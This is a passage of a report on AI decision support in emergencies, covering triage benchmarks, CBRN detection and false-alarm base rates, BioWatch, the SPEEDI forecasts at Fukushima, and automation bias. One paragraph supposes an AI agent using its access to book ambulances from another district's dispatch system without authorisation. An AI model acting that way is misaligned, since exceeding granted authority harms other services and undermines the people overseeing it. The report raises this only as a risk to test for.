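Yuan and colleagues tested no human pilots and gave the agents no handbook or checklist, although pilots use checklists. The scores therefore can't show whether an agent would do better or worse than a person, or how much the right documents would help. The test is also a limited comparison with emergency management, because aircraft procedures have written correct answers, while an incident commander often has to work out what to do as the situation changes.

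### Triage and disaster planning

Mass-casualty triage sorts injured people by urgency when there are too few staff to treat everyone at once. Undertriage makes a critical patient wait, and overtriage uses staff on someone who could have waited. *Management of mass casualty incidents* (2025), a clinical guideline, cites evidence that links both errors to deaths among the critically injured.

*Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* (2025) tested six LLMs on mass-casualty dilemmas written by health professionals. Most beat random guessing, which is a low standard for deciding who gets treated first. Scores fell when researchers included ethical principles in the prompt or worded it to mislead the model. A tool this sensitive to wording is risky when used by a paramedic typing in a hurry.

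Larger tests come from ordinary hospital emergency departments. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) compared seven LLMs' decisions with doctors' decisions about 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The best models agreed with the doctors in 61.7% of cases. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini pairs of notes about children. It picked the sicker child 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

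People make many triage errors too. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* (2026) reports 75.4% accuracy in a full-scale exercise and earlier figures of 63.3% and 70.0%. These figures can't be compared with the 61.7% from the Greek study, because the patients and triage categories were different. That study also used the doctors' decisions as the correct answers, so any disagreement counted as an LLM error, even if the doctor was wrong.

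Some tests of newer models use written cases instead of real patients. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written cases of urological emergencies, some made harder with misleading cues. But a written case usually contains the facts needed to solve it, while a paramedic at a train crash may know only the pulse and breathing rate of a patient who can't speak.

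AI performance in triage can depend on information that responders may not have. *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark* (Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman, 2025) compared predictions of which patients would deteriorate, made with full hospital data and with the sparser data that might be available in the field, and found gaps in performance between the two. *Syn-STARTS* (2025) generates artificial cases for START, a simple triage method used at disaster scenes, so that researchers can test LLMs on many more cases. These tests can show whether a model follows the method, but they can't replace tests on real casualties.

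SAPEA found that research on LLMs in crises was still sparse. Disaster plans are harder to score than triage decisions, because two good plans for the same flood may have little in common. To test planning, experienced emergency managers would need to judge the plans without knowing who or what wrote them. Ideally, an exercise would also test whether each plan works.

### Which limits still hold in late 2026

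SAPEA published its review in December 2025, and some of the models in the research it drew on are already out of date. Of its concerns, the one about local context has the clearest support from the 2026 tests. Yuan and colleagues identified 20 procedure-based tasks on which several models had made the same plausible mistake, and compared them with 20 others that were equally hard for the weakest models. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 80% of runs on the comparison tasks but 40% on the tasks with shared mistakes. Better models seem to miss fewer steps, but progress is slower where general knowledge conflicts with a local rule.

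This limit may be partly due to the information people give the model. The agents had no handbook, so their errors don't show how an agent would perform with one. An emergency agency could supply its own plans, maps and contact lists. That might prevent many local errors, but it would not make up for unwritten knowledge or outdated contact lists.

AI also still gives invented and outdated facts, as the Isaias graphic and the flood answers show. Neither case gives an error rate for current models, which may well be lower than it was a year ago. SAPEA's advice that people keep checking facts still makes sense for anything an agency tells the public, because even a rare error could send people the wrong way.

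The evidence on calibration and new situations is less clear. SAPEA's warning about overconfidence draws partly on research from 2017, and the newer tests of triage and cockpit procedures don't show whether the latest models' confidence can be trusted. SAPEA also says that AI cannot rethink a problem when the first approach fails, but it bases this on a 1995 theory of how people make sense of crises, not on a test of AI. The claim may already be too strong, but tests that use known problems with fixed answers can't settle it. SAPEA's objection to leaving moral trade-offs to AI doesn't depend on how accurate the models are.

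Agents that can act may also exceed their authorised scope. An agent told to find more ambulances might book vehicles through a neighbouring district's dispatch system because it had access, even though nobody had authorised this and the district needed the vehicles. AeroCopilotBench could not test for this, because the agents had a fixed set of 12 tools and could not affect anything outside the cockpit. Inside the cockpit, the simulator carried out every valid command, including dangerous ones. An agent that follows its procedures correctly could still exceed its authority, so an agency would have to test both whether it follows procedures and whether it stays within its authority before connecting it to live systems.

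## How far can automation go in a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incident?

In a CBRN incident, responders often can't see the hazard or safely approach it, so they rely on instruments and calculations for facts that a fire officer can get by looking at the smoke. They have to detect a release, identify the substance, estimate the source term, run a dispersion model, draw a hazard map and then turn the map into advice about protective action. Software can already do part of each step. It is best at measuring and calculating, and much less dependable at deciding whether a rare alarm is real, or when nobody knows how much has escaped.

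An error at one stage carries into the next. If an instrument mistakes one gas for another, the dispersion model can run perfectly and still map the wrong danger.

### Detecting a release

Specialists have traditionally carried instruments into the affected area and taken readings by hand. Kegyes, Süle and Abonyi (2024), in *Machine learning-based decision support framework for CBRN protection*, point out that this method can detect low concentrations but is slow, because people have to travel, measure and sometimes wait for laboratory results. Networks of cheap sensors react sooner and cover more ground, though each sensor is less accurate.

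Machine learning helps combine sensor readings. Kegyes and colleagues describe a method in which software estimates the extent of a cloud as data arrive from several kinds of sensor. It can also use observations from people at the scene. The software still takes in faulty readings but gives them low reliability scores. A specialist has to set up the method in advance.

Detection time depends on the hazard. Alan Samuels, a U.S. Army research chemist, wrote in May 2026 that a hyperspectral camera, which records many more bands of light than an ordinary one, can detect and identify a gas almost at once if the release is in view. Airborne bacteria can take more than a day, because a filter has to collect them and a laboratory has to test the filter. In both cases, a specialist still has to judge whether the alarm means a release.

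### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a detector catches 99% of releases and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of tests when there is no release. Suppose one test in a million takes place during a release. A billion tests would then include 1,000 releases, and the detector would catch 990 of them. The other 999,999,000 tests would produce about a million false alarms. The chance that any given alarm was caused by a release is therefore about 1 in 1,000.

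The 99% is the share of releases that set off an alarm, and it is easy to mistake for the share of alarms that come from a release. A duty officer who gets an alarm needs the second figure, which is about 0.1%.

The same result follows from a short formula:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate)

Each alarm multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. One alarm therefore raises odds of one in a million to about 1 to 1,010. An alarm from a second, independent detector multiplies them by 990 again, to about 0.98 to 1, or roughly a one in two chance.

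The probability of a release before any alarm depends on the circumstances. If a train has derailed and callers are coughing, it may already be 1 in 100, and a single alarm then raises it to about 91%. A person who knows about the derailment can therefore conclude more from one alarm than software that receives only the sensor data. The software could use the same fact, but only if someone has connected it to the emergency call records.

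### When two detectors make the same mistake

A second alarm is strong evidence only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. Suppose a town has two gas sensors of the same design that both react to a cleaning product. When a nearby factory washes its floors with that product, both give an alarm. The second alarm adds almost no evidence, because the product that set off one sensor was bound to set off the other.

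Even a small overlap in what causes the two detectors' false alarms makes them give false alarms together much more often. The table uses the same billion tests and changes only the share of false alarms caused by something that always fools both detectors.

| False alarms with a shared cause | Real releases that set off both | False alarms from both | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
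| None | 980 | 1,000 | about 1 in 2 |
| 1% | 980 | 10,990 | about 1 in 12 |
| 90% | 980 | 900,100 | about 1 in 920 |

When two sensors share 90% of their mistakes, a second alarm adds little evidence to the first. A better check uses a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory test that works on another principle, or a call to the hospital to ask whether anyone is ill. Software that multiplies the odds as if every sensor were independent will report near certainty when there is still real doubt. Someone who knows how the instruments work has to specify in the software which mistakes they share.

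### BioWatch

Since 2003, the US BioWatch programme has tested city air for signs of a biological attack. *Biosurveillance* (2015), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how it worked at the time. About 600 collectors in more than 30 areas drew air through filters. Staff fetched the filters by hand and took them to public health laboratories, which tested them for genetic material from five threat agents. Sampling took up to 24 hours, transport up to 4 and testing up to 8, so a result could come as late as 36 hours after the agent reached the filter.

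The laboratory ran one test for each agent. If a test was positive, it ran several more on the same sample, each for a different genetic signature of that agent. If those were positive too, it declared a "BioWatch Actionable Result". The extra tests reduce some errors, but they all examine the same material. A harmless bacterium closely related to a dangerous one may carry several of the same signatures and so test positive on all of them.

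BioWatch declared 149 of these results from 2003 to 2014, and none turned out to involve an attack or a threat to public health. Most were for the bacterium that causes tularaemia, or rabbit fever, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). Scientists familiar with the system told the newspaper that harmless relatives of the bacterium seemed to have triggered them.

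Officials disagreed about whether these results were false positives. The Department of Homeland Security, which ran BioWatch, said they were not, because the system had detected something in the environment, even if it was harmless. Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention called all 149 false positives, according to the trade publication HSToday. Part of the dispute is about whether a detector only has to find its target or has to identify a danger to people. A test can correctly find the genetic sequence it was built to find and still give a false alarm to a health officer who has to decide whether to hand out antibiotics, if nobody is in danger.

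The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported tense discussions about whether to order mass evacuations, distribute emergency medicines or close major venues. In 2005, officials in Washington considered closing the National Mall. Each time, the health authorities decided to disregard the alarm.

There were few false alarms for the amount of testing. If 600 collectors had each produced one sample a day for 12 years, the laboratories would have tested about 2.6 million samples, with one false alarm for every 18,000. The network was smaller at first, so the actual rate was somewhat higher, but probably still far below the 1 in 1,000 in the example above. However, every alarm was false, because there were no attacks.

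Under the programme's rules, a local committee of health officials, first responders and others decided how to respond to each result. Their seemingly perfect record can't show whether they would recognise a real attack, because a committee that ignored every alarm without thinking would have the same record.

GAO also found that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information about how many attacks BioWatch would catch. Nobody can release live agents over a city as a test, so the department relied on laboratory chambers and harmless substitutes, and it had not set performance requirements for judging the results. BioWatch's managers could not have supplied the 99% figure in the worked example.

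The department also tried to automate the whole process. Its planned replacement, Gen-3, would have collected air, tested it and sent the result to officials in under 6 hours, without anyone handling a filter. The department cancelled Gen-3 in April 2014 after difficulties in testing and an analysis that it believed showed too little advantage for the cost. GAO thought the benefits of faster detection were uncertain, because the number of lives saved depends on how quickly people respond.

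Automation would also have increased the number of tests. A machine that tests every 4 to 6 hours runs four to six times as many tests as a laboratory that tests once a day. If the false alarm rate per test had stayed the same, officials would have faced four to six false alarms a month instead of about one.

### Identifying the substance

After a transport or factory accident, responders can often identify the chemical quickly without AI. The commander at the chlorine derailment, for example, can read the shipping papers. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), an American review, notes that site inventories and shipping manifests make the chemicals easy to identify in many incidents. When these records are missing, responders have to rely on what they see, patients' symptoms and instruments.

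A nerve agent can cause a seizure and then cardiac arrest, but so can several common illnesses that paramedics see far more often. Nerve agent cases are so rare that a paramedic who assumes illness will almost always be right, and the same rarity makes sensor alarms hard to interpret. According to the National Academies, civilian responders are also unlikely to have the near-real-time detectors that the US Army uses, or the money and staff time to buy them and learn to use them.

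Software can compare an instrument's reading with a library of known substances, and machine learning can help when the signal is noisy or mixed. But a program that always returns the closest match will return a match even for a substance that isn't in the library. A chemist has to check whether the match is good enough and whether it fits the smell, the container and the symptoms.

Hazardous-materials teams usually consult at least three references, because technical books sometimes contradict each other. Rick Edinger and Gregory Noll, two veteran American responders, describe this "rule of threes" in Fire Engineering's *Hazmat Response and Artificial Intelligence*. They hope AI will combine thousands of chemical databases in under a minute. This would save a lot of reading but could weaken the rule, because a chatbot and two phone apps may all take their figures from the same database.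 A commander who consulted all three would then be relying on a single reference, so she would need to see where each answer came from.

### Estimating the source term

A commander who has identified chlorine still needs to know how much is leaking. She can't see the hole, and sending a crew to look would put them in the gas. Software can instead estimate the release by working backwards from measurements taken downwind.

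Suppose a model that assumes a leak of 1 kilogram per second predicts 4 parts per million (ppm) of chlorine at the care home. A monitor there reads 12 ppm. For many substances, concentration rises in proportion to the amount released, so

estimated release rate = assumed rate × (measured concentration ÷ predicted concentration)

which gives 1 × (12 ÷ 4) = 3 kilograms per second. For a heavy gas such as chlorine the proportion holds only roughly.

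If the wind reading is slightly off, the model may put the care home at the edge of the cloud and predict 0.4 ppm there instead of 4. The same monitor reading then implies a leak of 30 kilograms per second, which is ten times too high. The calculation is just as quick, and nothing in the result reveals the error. More monitors would help, as would machine learning that quickly tries many combinations of wind and leak rate and keeps those that fit the readings. If a wide range of leak rates fits equally well, the program should display the whole range.

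Militaries are starting to use software of this kind. Samuels describes a US Army programme that combines data from CBRN and other sources and projects the likely source terms and downwind hazards. He doesn't report how accurate the projections are, and he leaves CBRN specialists responsible for applying the tools properly.

### From a dispersion model to a hazard map

Running the dispersion model is the most automated step. Kegyes and colleagues report that several automated programs are already in live use, and that algorithms can prepare the weather data from forecasts without human help. These data include wind speed and direction at several heights, temperature, rain and air stability. Specialists still have to judge whether the data suit the location, because a regional forecast may miss cold air that drains down a valley at night and carries chlorine with it.

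A single map can look more certain than it is. Running the model many times with slightly different winds shows which streets are in danger in nearly every run and which in only a few. Participants at a European workshop reported by NERIS (2015), a network for nuclear emergency preparedness, said that existing decision-support systems dealt too little with uncertainty and that decision-makers needed clearer explanations of the models' limits. *Uncertainty in Emergency Response Public Health Decisions*, a proposed report from the US radiation protection body NCRP, would cover how to express such uncertainty to decision-makers.

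Simplifying a plume map for officials can remove the signs that it may be wrong. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose NARAC software models plumes for US agencies, makes two versions. Specialists get the source term, the weather data and the measurements, while officials get a plain-language briefing with only the essentials. This is sensible because a mayor doesn't have time to absorb the technical version, but she won't know when the source term is a guess unless a specialist tells her.

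### The SPEEDI forecasts at Fukushima

When an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011, Japan had an automated system for forecasting where radioactive material would travel. The System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information (SPEEDI) ran throughout the accident, but its forecasts did not guide the evacuation.

The Fukushima Dai-ichi plant was supposed to send the source term automatically. The government's Investigation Committee explained the failure in *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* (2012). Reactor data had to pass through a small relay device in a building without an emergency generator, and the device stopped at 14:47 when the earthquake cut the power. It was not connected to a backup battery because the plant's owner, TEPCO, had found in November 2010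 that the cable was too short and had not returned to finish the work. The battery might have lasted only two hours, and by then the government's dedicated data line had also failed.

SPEEDI's operator, the Nuclear Safety Technology Center, kept running the system without the data. Every hour it assumed a release of 1 becquerel per hour, a tiny standard amount, and mapped where it would go. The maps showed the plume's direction and which places would get more of the release than others. Calculating doses required multiplying the results by the real release rate, which nobody knew. For several days, the hourly maps covered a square only 25 kilometres across and forecast only two hours ahead.

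The operators sent the maps to the government bodies responsible, including the science ministry and the nuclear regulator, NISA. Officials could also order special forecasts. According to *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, an assessment by Chino, a scientist at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, NISA's emergency centre had a forecast by 13:42 on 12 March for a planned release of gas from Unit 1 at 14:00. After the explosion there at 15:36, it had another by 16:49. On 15 March, 51 minutes after people heard an explosion at around 6:00, it received a forecast that contamination would reach the northwest by evening.

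The US embassy in Tokyo also had SPEEDI maps and forwarded them on 15 March, Washington time, according to an email later released by the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 2011). The Japanese government published its first SPEEDI result on 23 March. It began publishing the rest a few weeks later and finished on 3 May.

The government based its evacuation orders on circles around the plant. On the evening of 11 March it ordered people within 3 kilometres to leave, and the next day it extended the order to 10 and then 20 kilometres. On 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors, but some left anyway. The city of Minami Soma helped those who wanted to go, and many went to the village of Iitate and the town of Kawamata. The town of Namie moved its residents to Nihonmatsu. The Investigation Committee concluded that people from Minami Soma and Namie who set out at around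 15:00 had probably travelled in the same direction as the plume.

The agencies did not use the maps for evacuation because they believed that a forecast based on an assumed release could not show actual doses. They were right about the doses, but a family choosing a road needs to know which way the plume is heading, and the maps could have shown this without any source term. The science ministry used SPEEDI in this way for its own staff. Chino cites the ministry's report that a forecast helped it send a monitoring team quickly to the high-dose area in the northwest. On the evening of 15 March, a ministry car in Namie measured 330 microsieverts per hour, thousands of times the normal background.

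It was also unclear who was responsible for acting on the maps. At a meeting on 16 March, the chief cabinet secretary asked the Nuclear Safety Commission to evaluate the radiation measurements, and nobody mentioned SPEEDI. The science ministry took this to mean that the commission should run SPEEDI and publish its results. The commission accepted the operators the ministry sent, but didn't think it had taken over the system. The ministry's later investigation could not establish whether its officials had discussed releasing the forecasts for evacuation, a failure The Japan Times criticised in *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012).

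### Could the forecasts have helped?

The inquiries disagreed about whether officials should have used SPEEDI for the evacuation. According to Chino's summary, the Investigation Committee, an independent commission and the government's report to the International Atomic Energy Agency all concluded that officials should have done so. The parliamentary inquiry found the forecasts of limited use for that purpose and called for better emergency monitoring instead.

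Chino compared the forecasts with monitoring-post readings that Fukushima Prefecture published in September 2012. On 12, 15 and 16 March, when the wind changed abruptly, the hourly maps followed the plume's movements with a lag of up to about three hours. They failed in nearly calm air on the mornings of 12 and 13 March, when small amounts of radioactive material drifted in various directions. Chino concluded that the forecasts were probably accurate enough to help officials decide when people in the northwest should shelter or leave, provided the officials allowed for such errors.

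The case for using the forecasts is strongest for 15 March. The forecast that arrived at 6:51 showed the release heading northwest, about eight hours before people left in that direction at 15:00. An official who feared that the release would continue could have warned them off that road. Nobody knew that morning how long it would continue, but sending people another way would have done little harm if the forecast had been wrong.

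The same maps could have led to harm on 12 March. Through the early morning they showed the plume blowing out to sea. If an official had cancelled the 10-kilometre evacuation because of this, people would have been at home when the wind turned inland in the afternoon, shortly before the explosion. The evacuation circle was crude, but it didn't depend on the wind. The forecasts were therefore better suited to choosing routes and timing than to deciding that people near the plant were safe.

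The Nuclear Safety Commission eventually obtained a source term by working backwards from measurements. It started around 17 March and on 23 March estimated that children in some areas outside the evacuation zone might have received high thyroid doses. The government judged the figures too high because they were based on a child spending 24 hours a day outdoors, and it ordered measurements before it would enlarge the zone. Surveys in three municipalities at the end of March found no child above the screening level. Officials responded to an uncertain calculation by ordering measurements, and they could have done the same with the earlier maps.

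Opinion in Japan later split over SPEEDI. A research project on the controversy found, in its *2022 Fiscal Year Final Research Report*, that such systems can lead some people to expect too much and others to reject them entirely, which harms preparedness. Both sides judge the software as a whole, though it deserved a different amount of trust for its forecasts of direction than for doses, which were missing.

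### Robots and drones

Better measurements would have made the Fukushima forecasts more useful, but people had to take them. On 12 March a military helicopter flew to a sports park to collect a radiation monitoring team. It landed at about 13:00 and left ten minutes later without the team, which arrived by 14:30. The science ministry and the military later gave the Investigation Committee different accounts of the agreed time. The ministry made its first measurements from the air on 25 March, after the United States had flown its own survey.

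A drone can take such measurements without a crew on board. In the system Samuels describes, a laser scanner first shows where a cloud is and how dense it is. A drone then flies into the cloud and either identifies the substance with an onboard sensor or brings back a sample for specialists to analyse. The scan can't identify the substance. In one example, it detected two plumes, one from a harmless substitute for a biological agent and one from a burning tyre.

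Robots also do physical work. At Fukushima, operators used remote-controlled machines to clear contaminated rubble, and on 27 April 2011 they removed enough to fill three containers, according to a NISA news release (2011). The work is slow, but it spares people radiation exposure. Protective clothing does not always prevent exposure. The National Academies cite a first responder to the Skripal poisoning in England who was exposed despite reportedly wearing protective equipment.

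There is a strong case for letting a drone choose its own flight path inside a closed area, because if it fails, the commander loses little more than the drone and some time. Machine learning can help it follow a plume or choose the most informative place for its next reading. A specialist still has to judge what the readings mean. If the drone detects no chlorine above the roofs, there may still be some in low ground near a care home, and a commander who takes "not detected" to mean "safe" could send a crew into the gas.

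Drones depend on communications and often on satellite navigation, both of which can fail. *Artificial Intelligence Supported Field Recognition of Biological, Chemical and Environmental Threats* (Jędrasiak, 2026) proposes software that marks uncertain positions and keeps confirmed measurements separate from unverified reports. The proposal is for wartime, when interference with navigation is common, but a drone that reports the wrong street would be just as misleading after a train crash. The paper presents a design but no performance data.

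### From a map to protective-action advice

The warning authority in the chlorine example has to choose between evacuation and sheltering indoors. Software can compare the two in minutes by combining the forecast with the number of people in each street, the time they need to leave and how quickly gas gets into a house. It can't account for the care home having two staff on duty and no bus unless somebody enters that information. The comparison also has to include the harm that evacuation itself can do to frail people.

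Officials can begin protective action before they have a source term. The NRC reports that many American response organisations already take some early protective action when a nuclear plant declares a Site Area Emergency, the second most serious of four levels. The trigger is the condition of the plant, which its operators may know before anyone can estimate a release. Officials then use forecasts and measurements to adjust these actions. Acting early saves time but is less precise, and will sometimes move people who would have been safe at home.

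NRC staff have argued that assessment data should go only to the responsible state and local officials, who have the training and experience to understand them. But training alone is not enough, because trained officials at Fukushima had the maps and still did not use them for evacuation. Somebody also needs the explicit task of turning the forecast into advice, with permission to give incomplete advice such as "Don't drive northwest this afternoon", which would have been enough at Fukushima.

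Recent proposals keep that task with people. Jędrasiak uses AI to rank gaps in the information, show uncertainty and organise reports, and leaves decisions on warning, sampling, isolation, evacuation and standing down to human commanders. In *Advanced Modeling and Management Strategies for Nuclear and Radiological Incidents*, Min (2026) reviews nuclear emergency tools and argues that models should set out the choices and their trade-offs rather than prescribe the best one. Neither author reports that commanders made better decisions using these designs.

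### Too few incidents to learn from

Machine learning needs examples, and serious CBRN incidents are rare. The National Academies cite a database with about 30 acts of terrorism involving chemicals in the United States between 1970 and 2020. Another database, which uses different criteria, lists 68 cases between 1990 and 2020. The review counts more than 25,000 incidents with hazardous materials in transport. A model can learn a good deal about transport leaks from these incidents, but very little about deliberate attacks.

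High overall accuracy can again hide a model's failure on rare cases. A model that labels every seizure as illness could be right every time in tests that include no nerve agent cases, and still miss a seizure caused by a nerve agent.

Jack Rabbit, a series of American experiments, fills part of the gap by releasing industrial chemicals under controlled conditions. Its third phase concentrates on large releases of ammonia. The measurements can improve dispersion models and emergency guidance for both accidents and attacks. The National Academies expect models to be more accurate for chemicals whose physical properties are known, so predictions should be better for chlorine or ammonia than for an unidentified substance.

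Developers can also train a model on as many simulated incidents as they like. But the model learns whatever the simulation gets wrong, and a test on more simulated incidents won't reveal the mistake. Tests with harmless substitutes have a similar weakness. GAO noted that laboratory chambers leave out weather, dust and smoke, so a detector that works in a chamber may do worse in a street. This is distribution shift again, and there are hardly any real incidents to measure it with.

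Research on CBRN and AI is at an early stage. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (RAND, 2026), Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini set out a research agenda based on five workshops with experts in AI safety and CBRN deterrence. They expect AI to improve detection, decision-making and crisis response, but also to help states and other groups develop more sophisticated weapons. They want research on how AI and CBRN risks affect each other, on policy, and on ways to assess risk and manage crises.

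Their agenda is written for American defence policy and focuses heavily on deterrence and competition with China. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security. Fire services and health departments have more ordinary questions, such as whether software shortens the time between the first call about a strange smell and the correct identification of the substance. They could start to answer this question with records of the chemical accidents they already attend.

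## Do people catch the machine's errors when they check its advice?

People catch some errors, but they can also add new ones by rejecting advice that was right. Suppose that software for sorting emergency calls makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a call handler reviews them all. She corrects 20 of the wrong ones, which leaves 30 errors, but she also overturns 30 of the 950 right ones, which adds 30 more. Her review raises the total from 50 errors to 60, even though she caught 40% of the system's mistakes and rejected only about 3% of its good advice.

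Put as a formula,

errors after review = wrong recommendations missed + right recommendations overturned

Checking reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more recommendations than she wrongly overturns. This gets harder as the system improves, because it makes fewer errors for her to find and gives more good advice that she might wrongly overturn. The table assumes that she always catches 40% of the errors.

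| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Right recommendations she can overturn before checking does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| 50 | 20 | 20 of 950 (2.1%) |
| 10 | 4 | 4 of 990 (0.4%) |

A count treats all errors equally. If the 20 errors she corrected were cardiac arrests that the software had missed, and the 30 she added were ambulances sent to people who didn't need them, most services would welcome her work. If the 30 were instead real arrests that she had downgraded, her review would have done serious harm. An agency therefore has to record both kinds of error and what each one led to.

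### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a duty officer sends evacuees down a road that the software recommends, although a crew has radioed that it is flooded. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a damage map shows a collapsed school as intact, so the person using the map overlooks the collapse. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look.

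Advice can also influence people who don't accept it outright. Their own estimates shift towards the first figure they see, an effect called anchoring. A commander who would have set a cordon at 300 metres might choose 200 after software suggests 100, and think of the 200 as her own judgement.

The opposite error is to reject good advice. A call handler who has had three false alerts in a morning may ignore the fourth, which is real. Telling staff to be more suspicious of the software may reduce automation bias, but it can also make them reject more good advice. To reduce both errors, staff have to get better at distinguishing good advice from bad.

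### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether AI alerts help dispatchers at Copenhagen's emergency medical service recognise cardiac arrests. Their trial, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran from September 2018 to December 2019. A model analysed calls and estimated every second how likely it was that the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or withheld it. Dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert. If they accepted it, they had to immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

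The main comparison covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the model had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with alerts and 90.5% without. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = .15, the probability of a difference at least this large if the alerts had no effect). The alerts didn't speed up recognition either. It took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the model had identified the arrests about 20 seconds earlier.

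Across all the calls it processed, the model found 85.0% of the cardiac arrests, and the dispatchers found 77.5%. But only 0.7% of the calls were about cardiac arrests, so about four in five alerts were false, and a dispatcher who doubted any particular alert would usually have been right.

If the dispatchers had accepted every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances to people who weren't in cardiac arrest, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. This would have increased the number of ambulances sent by 2.7%. That may be worthwhile on a quiet night, but in a storm, when every ambulance is already out, another patient may die as a result.

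The trial is weaker evidence against the alerts than it appears. Blomberg and colleagues chose the number of calls assuming a ten-point difference, but dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 points. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit of two or three points. Dispatchers may also have learned from earlier alerts what to listen for, which would have improved their performance on calls without alerts. Blomberg and colleagues think in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

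The main comparison also excluded false alerts, so it shows how dispatchers responded to correct alerts but not whether false ones misled them.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect.

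The right comparison depends on the agency's alternatives. If it has to keep a person in the decision, it should compare how well people decide with the software and without it. On average, they do better with it. If the agency could let the software act alone, it also has to check whether adding a person improves on the software's own results.

Whether people and AI do better together than either does alone depends largely on who is better at the task. In experiments where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, beating the people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations.

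Two of the experiments show the contrast well because they used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, but they would have reached 73% by accepting all its suggestions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

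An experienced commander at a house fire is probably like the people identifying birds. At an unfamiliar chemical release, she may be more like those judging hotel reviews. However, the AI may also be poor at such releases because it has had few to learn from, and then neither can make up for the other's weakness.

On average, explanations and confidence scores from the AI made no significant difference. The type of participant didn't either, although some experiments used doctors and others used students or online workers. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular tool will perform. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how most emergency decision support is meant to work.

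### What newer studies found

Newer experiments separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, which shows more directly whether people catch its errors.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered factual knowledge, long texts and deception. On questions where the model was least confident, participants saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy on 122 of these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

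Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. Seeing its answers raised people's accuracy on those questions by 17.4 percentage points (p = .006). On questions the model got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance (p = .213). Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. But the questions the model got wrong may have been harder for people too, and the suggestions gave them less useful information. The model's wrong answers didn't help people find the right ones, but they didn't lower people's accuracy on average either.

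Passing uncertain questions to people raised accuracy on the full test set only slightly, from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3% with the best method. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence scores didn't reliably identify those. A service that plans to send only the doubtful cases to a duty officer would face the same problem if its software gave high confidence scores to its mistakes.

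Some kinds of AI help make people less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online raters whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. Nine groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output, and a tenth worked alone. The main analysis covered 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low. On these, people working alone were more accurate than the AI.

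When the AI's verdict was wrong, raters who saw it with its reasoning and evidence, or with a confidence score, did significantly worse than raters who worked alone. Raters who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse. Designers add reasons and confidence scores to help people check advice, but in this case the additions seem to have made wrong advice more convincing. They also made right advice more convincing. The two effects may cancel out, which could explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no average benefit from explanations or confidence scores.

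Raters who saw only the search results and quotations, without the AI's verdict, did best. When the AI was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, which was not a significant difference.

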